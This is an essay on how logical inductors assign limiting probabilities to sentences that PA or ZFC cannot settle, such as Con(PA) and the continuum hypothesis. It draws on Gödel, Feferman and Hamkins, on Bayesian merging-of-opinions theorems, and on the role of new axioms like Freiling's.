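"PA is inconsistent" means that a program searching for a contradiction in PA eventually halts. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, and a probability of 0.50 that it halts is inaccurate. A common penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If PA is consistent, the penalty is 0.25 for a limit of 0.50, about 0.98 for 0.99, and 0.0001 for 0.01.

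Because of non-dogmatism, every logical inductor over PA incurs some penalty on "PA is inconsistent", but a penalty of 0.98 is much larger than one of 0.0001. The same is true of any other Σ1 sentence that PA leaves open, since all of them are false. Trading never reveals such an error, because PA neither proves nor refutes the sentence, so shares in it never settle.

A defender might say that the 0.50 only measures the weight the reasoner gives to completions in which the program "halts" after a nonstandard number of steps. On that reading the number isn't wrong, but nobody should use it to bet on the program.

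Sentences with more quantifiers are harder to check, but the case for their having truth values is similar. Suppose that PA does not settle whether there are infinitely many twin primes. For each number m, there either is or isn't a pair of twin primes above m. If "every number" refers to a definite collection, the general claim is also true or false, even if no finite calculation can show which. The same reasoning covers any number of quantifiers. So if the standard numbers form a definite collection, every arithmetical sentence has a right answer, even though a logical inductor's limit assigns probability 0 to their all being answered correctly together.

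### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis (CH) states that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable, meaning its members can be put in a list, or as large as the set of all real numbers. Gödel proved that ZFC cannot refute CH, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that it cannot prove CH, both assuming that ZFC is consistent. The probability that a logical inductor over ZFC assigns to CH therefore converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

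Gödel thought that a proof of CH's independence would leave open whether CH is true. *Da li je Kantorov problem kontinuuma problem?*, a Serbian article, translates a passage from his 1947 essay on the continuum problem. He argues there that if the axioms of set theory describe a well-determined reality, CH must be true or false in it. If the known axioms can't decide CH, then they describe that reality incompletely.

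Hugh Woodin has tried to complete the description. *The set-theoretic multiverse* (Hamkins 2011) recounts that he first argued against the continuum hypothesis (CH), using a strong system called Ω-logic, and later proposed to settle it in favour of CH by constructing a universe called ultimate-L. Both arguments depend on technical conjectures. A realist such as Gödel would see this reversal as an ordinary change of mind about a matter of fact.

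Realists also have an argument from Georg Kreisel, whose work is discussed in *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021). Kreisel considered the axioms of set theory in second-order logic, where one can quantify over all collections of sets. In their intended interpretation, these axioms fix the sets of real numbers precisely enough that CH has the same truth value in all their models. Either CH or its negation therefore follows from the axioms, though there may be no way to find out which.

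In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, Solomon Feferman (1997) doubts that CH is a definite question and calls it "inherently vague". To regard it as definite in Gödel's way, one has to believe in an independently existing totality of all sets of real numbers, which Feferman rejects as "completely implausible metaphysics". He is willing to treat set theory as a story, like *Hamlet*, in which many things are true and many are false, but some are left undetermined. Feferman had no such doubts about the natural numbers, so his argument leaves Con(PA) with a definite truth value.

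Feferman later proposed a formal test of definiteness. It uses a theory T that includes "A or not A" when the quantifiers in A range over a given set, such as the natural numbers, but not when they range over all sets. T therefore proves "A or not A" for every sentence of arithmetic. Feferman conjectured that T does not prove "CH or not CH", and Rathjen proved this in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2014). The test makes the view precise, but it is unlikely to persuade a realist, who would say that T leaves out the assumption in dispute.

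Hamkins takes a third position, that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that all these universes exist as fully as the realist's single one. In *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012), he explains that part of his aim was to separate the claim that a universe of sets exists from the claim that it is unique.

The main evidence for this multiverse comes from forcing, the method Cohen invented. Forcing extends a universe by adding a new object, much as mathematicians extended the real numbers by adding a square root of −1. Every universe has one such extension in which CH is true and another in which it is false, so Hamkins compares CH to a light switch. On this view CH is no longer an open problem, because the answer is the detailed knowledge set theorists already have of where it holds and where it fails.

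A realist can reply that the extensions are only useful fictions, since set theorists can simulate them inside the original universe. Hamkins objects that set theorists have extensive experience working in these extensions, which seem just as much like universes of sets as the original. That experience is hard to explain away, but it may only show that the axioms describe many structures, as a realist already accepts.

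Hamkins extends the doubt to the natural numbers. The standard proof that they are unique uses second-order logic and so refers to all sets of numbers. If the concept of set is not fixed, the proof does not fix the numbers either, and an arithmetic statement can be true in one model of ZFC and false in another. The same objection applies to Kreisel's argument about CH.

This doubt applies less to Con(PA) than to the consistency of ZFC. ZFC proves Con(PA), so Con(PA) holds in the number system of every model of ZFC. But if ZFC is consistent, some of its models contain a nonstandard "proof" of a contradiction from ZFC.

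It is difficult to question whether Con(PA) has a right answer without relying on the standard numbers. A sentence is independent if no finite proof settles it, and a proof is finite if its length is a standard number. If "standard number" had no definite meaning, neither would "independent", and it would be unclear what it meant for the market's prices to converge. Anyone who finds the theory of logical induction meaningful therefore has a good reason to accept that Con(PA) has a right answer, but no comparable reason to accept that CH has one.

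### What a price of 0.50 for CH would mean

On Gödel's view, a share in CH is really worth either a dollar or nothing, although nobody will ever collect the dollar, so a price of 0.50 would express ordinary ignorance. The squared penalty for that price is 0.25 whichever answer is right. The penalty for a price of 0.90 would be 0.01 if CH is true and 0.81 if it is false, so it makes sense to look for a reason to move the price.

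On Feferman's view, a share in CH has no definite value, and even coherence assumes too much, because it requires the limiting probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. Someone who thinks CH may be neither true nor false might want to assign probability 0.30 to both CH and its negation, which a logical inductor can't do in the limit. It could assign probability 0.50 to a different claim, such as that by 2100 most set theorists will accept an axiom implying CH. A share in that claim would eventually pay out or expire, but its price would be a forecast about set theorists rather than about CH.

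There is no natural way to count the universes in a multiverse, so a probability of 0.50 for CH has no clear reading as the proportion of universes in which CH holds. If we move from universe to universe by forcing and change whether CH holds each time, it holds in half the universes we visit. If we make it hold only at every tenth step, it holds in a tenth of them. *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023) describes CH on this view as true in some universes and "equally" false in others, but the view gives no way to turn that "equally" into a probability.

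The limit of a logical inductor over ZFC supplies weights, since it is a measure over completions of ZFC and each completion describes at least one model. A pluralist could use these weights to represent how much interest each kind of universe deserves. Hamkins allows pluralists to favor some universes over others. A weight of 0.90 for CH would then be no more accurate than 0.10, though it might suit some purposes better.

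### When shared evidence brings priors together

Suppose that an independent sentence φ does have a right answer. Subjective Bayesians have a standard reply to the worry that a prior might be far from it, which is that shared evidence eventually makes differences between priors unimportant. The best-known result of this kind is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, states it for two priors μ and ν over infinite sequences of bits. If μ gives probability 0 to every event to which ν gives probability 0, then with μ-probability 1,

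max over S of | ν(S | first n bits) − μ(S | first n bits) | → 0 as n grows.

(Strictly, the maximum is a least upper bound.) The events S include claims about the whole infinite sequence, so this is a very strong form of agreement. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if the two priors give probability 0 to the same events, the same conclusion holds with probability 1 under both. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later proved a converse, that priors merge in this sense only if the condition on zero probabilities holds.

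Zaffora Blando illustrates a failure of the condition with two priors. One treats the bits as tosses of a fair coin, and the other as tosses of a coin that gives 0 a third of the time. Both give every finite string positive probability. But the first assigns probability 1 to the long-run frequency of 0 being 1/2, while the second assigns probability 1 to its being 1/3. No finite number of tosses changes these probabilities, so the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors give the same event remains 1.

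To apply the theorem to logical priors, we can write a completion of PA as a sequence of bits, where the nth bit records whether the completion contains the nth sentence. By non-dogmatism, the limits of any two logical inductors over PA assign probability zero to the same finite strings, the ones PA refutes. The two coins show that this is not enough to meet the theorem's full condition. Any two limits would meet it in both directions if they were always within a constant factor of each other, but *Universal Inductors* leaves open whether they are.

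Still, some pairs satisfy the condition in at least one direction. When conditioning moves the limit for Con(PA) from 0.50 to above 0.999, the new limit gives no event more than twice its old probability, so any event that had probability 0 still does. By the theorem, the new reasoner should be certain that the old one's opinions will merge with its own. Yet after both have learned every theorem of PA, the old reasoner can still give Con(PA) a probability of 0.50 and the new one above 0.999.

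The theorem assumes more evidence than a deductive process provides, so there is no contradiction. Zaffora Blando explicitly assumes that the evidence eventually settles every event under consideration. For completions of PA, this would mean learning the bits one by one, including the bit for Con(PA). The deductive process reveals only the bits for theorems and their negations. Both limits already assign probability 1 to the values of those bits, so conditioning on them does not change either limit.

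The arbitrary order of the traders may always affect the probability of φ, but observation can remove its effect on predictions of ordinary data. Suppose that two inductors' languages include symbols b₁, b₂, … for unseen bits, and that the bits come from a process whose probabilities a program can compute, such as a coin that gives 0 a third of the time. The universal semimeasure gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, and both inductors' limits dominate the semimeasure, so neither limit gives probability zero to an event that has positive probability under the process. As more bits are observed, both limits' conditional probabilities almost surely merge with the true ones, and hence with each other.

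Zaffora Blando's own results replace the condition on zero probabilities with agreement about randomness. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a prior if it passes every Martin-Löf test. Each test is a series of sets of sequences that a program can list, where the nth set has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ under the prior, and a sequence fails if it belongs to every set. For a fair coin, heads has a long-run frequency of 1/2 in every random sequence, so two people who agree about which sequences are random also agree about many long-run regularities.

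Zaffora Blando shows that if every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for μ is also random for ν, then ν merges with μ. Agreement about weak 1-randomness, a weaker notion, is not enough, since it doesn't even guarantee that a sequence of fair tosses has the right long-run frequency. In *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) characterise Martin-Löf randomness using a weaker kind of merging, in which two reasoners need to agree only about the next bit.

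These results are for computable priors, and Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent prior over PA is computable. One could presumably adapt the results by giving the tests a halting oracle, which is enough to compute the limits of logical inductors. But finer compatibility conditions would not help with φ. Any coherent prior that gives φ probability 0.90 can be changed to give it 0.10 by shifting weight from the completions with φ to those without it, keeping the proportions within each group the same. The new probability of any event is between one ninth of and nine times the old one. The two priors therefore have the same random sequences and satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition in both directions, but no theorem of PA will reduce their disagreement about φ.

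### New axioms as a source of correction

If theorems can't correct the prior, perhaps a new axiom can. One candidate is Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which states that every set appears in a hierarchy built up by explicit definitions. It implies the continuum hypothesis (CH). If two logical inductors over ZFC have limiting probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for CH, and both accept the axiom, both probabilities go to 1.

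Their agreement does not show that A was right all along. Hamkins notes that most set theorists reject the axiom because they see no reason why all sets should be constructible. If the reasoners had accepted an axiom that refutes CH, both their probabilities for CH would have gone to 0. In each case, the correction is only as justified as the decision to accept the axiom.

Many of the axioms that set theorists take most seriously do not settle CH. They include large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that a large class of these axioms leaves CH open, and Feferman gives this as one reason for his doubts.

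Let α be the axiom that there is a measurable cardinal, one of the large cardinals their result covers. If α is consistent with ZFC, so is every combination of α or its negation with CH or its negation. The two limits could then be:

| Combination | Inductor A | Inductor B |
|---|---|---|
| CH and α | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| CH and not α | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Not CH and α | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Not CH and not α | 0.08 | 0.18 |

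Both reasoners give the axiom α a probability of 0.74, but accepting it raises A's probability for CH to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, and lowers B's to about 0.03. The gap between them grows from 0.80 to about 0.95. It would have narrowed if both had considered α nine times as probable given CH as given its negation, with A moving to about 0.99 and B to 0.50. The criterion does not favour widening the gap over narrowing it, or the reverse.

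Hamkins doubts that an acceptable axiom will ever settle CH. The traditional hope, which he calls the "dream solution", was to find a principle that everyone considers obviously true and then prove that it implies CH or its negation. Chris Freiling came close in 1986. Suppose a rule assigns a countable set of real numbers to each real number, and we throw two darts at the real line. Wherever the first lands, the second should almost surely miss the set assigned to that point. By symmetry, the first should also miss the set assigned to the second. Freiling's axiom is only the claim that, for every such rule, there are two points such that neither is in the set assigned to the other. Freiling proved that this axiom is equivalent to the negation of CH.

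Few mathematicians accepted this as a refutation of CH. They knew of badly behaved sets for which intuitions about random darts fail, and many came to distrust the axiom. Hamkins predicts the same reaction to any principle that settles CH, because set theorists have worked in universes where CH holds and in universes where it fails, and would no longer find the principle obvious.

This reaction is hard to reproduce by assigning a probability to CH. Suppose a reasoner gives Freiling's axiom 0.90 and CH 0.50, treats them as independent, and then learns that exactly one of them is true. Two possibilities remain: the axiom without CH, which had probability 0.45, and CH without the axiom, which had 0.05. Conditioning leaves the axiom at 0.90 and lowers CH to 0.10, as Freiling would have wanted. For the axiom to fall to 0.50 instead, CH would have had to start at 0.90. But then an equally plausible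 principle equivalent to CH would gain support, whereas Hamkins predicts that set theorists would distrust that principle too. A prior could reproduce this distrust only if, from the start, it counted the fact that a principle settles CH as evidence against the principle.

If Feferman is right, even a new axiom that everyone accepts can't correct the prior for CH. One contributor to the online discussion *Feferman on inherent vagueness of CH* argues that an axiom that settled a vague hypothesis would give it a new, sharper meaning, so we could not claim to have found the truth value of the original. Another contributor reads the charge of vagueness as a suspicion that no convincing principle that settles CH will ever appear. On that reading, Feferman and Hamkins predict much the same thing.

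In the 1947 essay, Gödel also suggested that we might accept an axiom that isn't obvious because of its success, much as we accept a theory in physics. A successful axiom would have many consequences that we can check without it, and would make them much easier to prove.

Before the limit, a reasoner's probabilities can represent some of this support. Suppose that α implies an arithmetical claim θ that nobody has yet proved, and that on some day α is priced at 0.20 and θ at 0.40. The conditional price of α given θ is then 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. If someone proves θ from the old axioms the next day, a reasoner who updates by conditioning will raise the price of α from 0.20 to 0.50.

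In the limit, this support disappears. A theorem θ has probability 1, so the conditional probability of α given θ equals the probability of α. Facts about easier proofs don't help, because a claim such as "θ has a proof from α of under a thousand symbols" is decidable and so has probability 0 or 1. The market's limiting price for α also need not reflect the earlier successes, since shares in α never pay out. The base theory refutes α if it refutes any of α's consequences, but no number of confirmed consequences forces α's limiting probability up.

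This is an important difference from physics, where a theory that has passed many tests still predicts observations that the prior did not already treat as certain. Someone who accepts Gödel's criterion can still use it to choose the prior, for example by giving more weight to completions whose axioms greatly shorten the proofs of known theorems. The criterion would then supply the kind of reason from outside the probability calculus that Norton's argument requires. It might well favour large cardinal axioms, but many of those do not settle CH, so favouring CH or its negation would need a separate reason.
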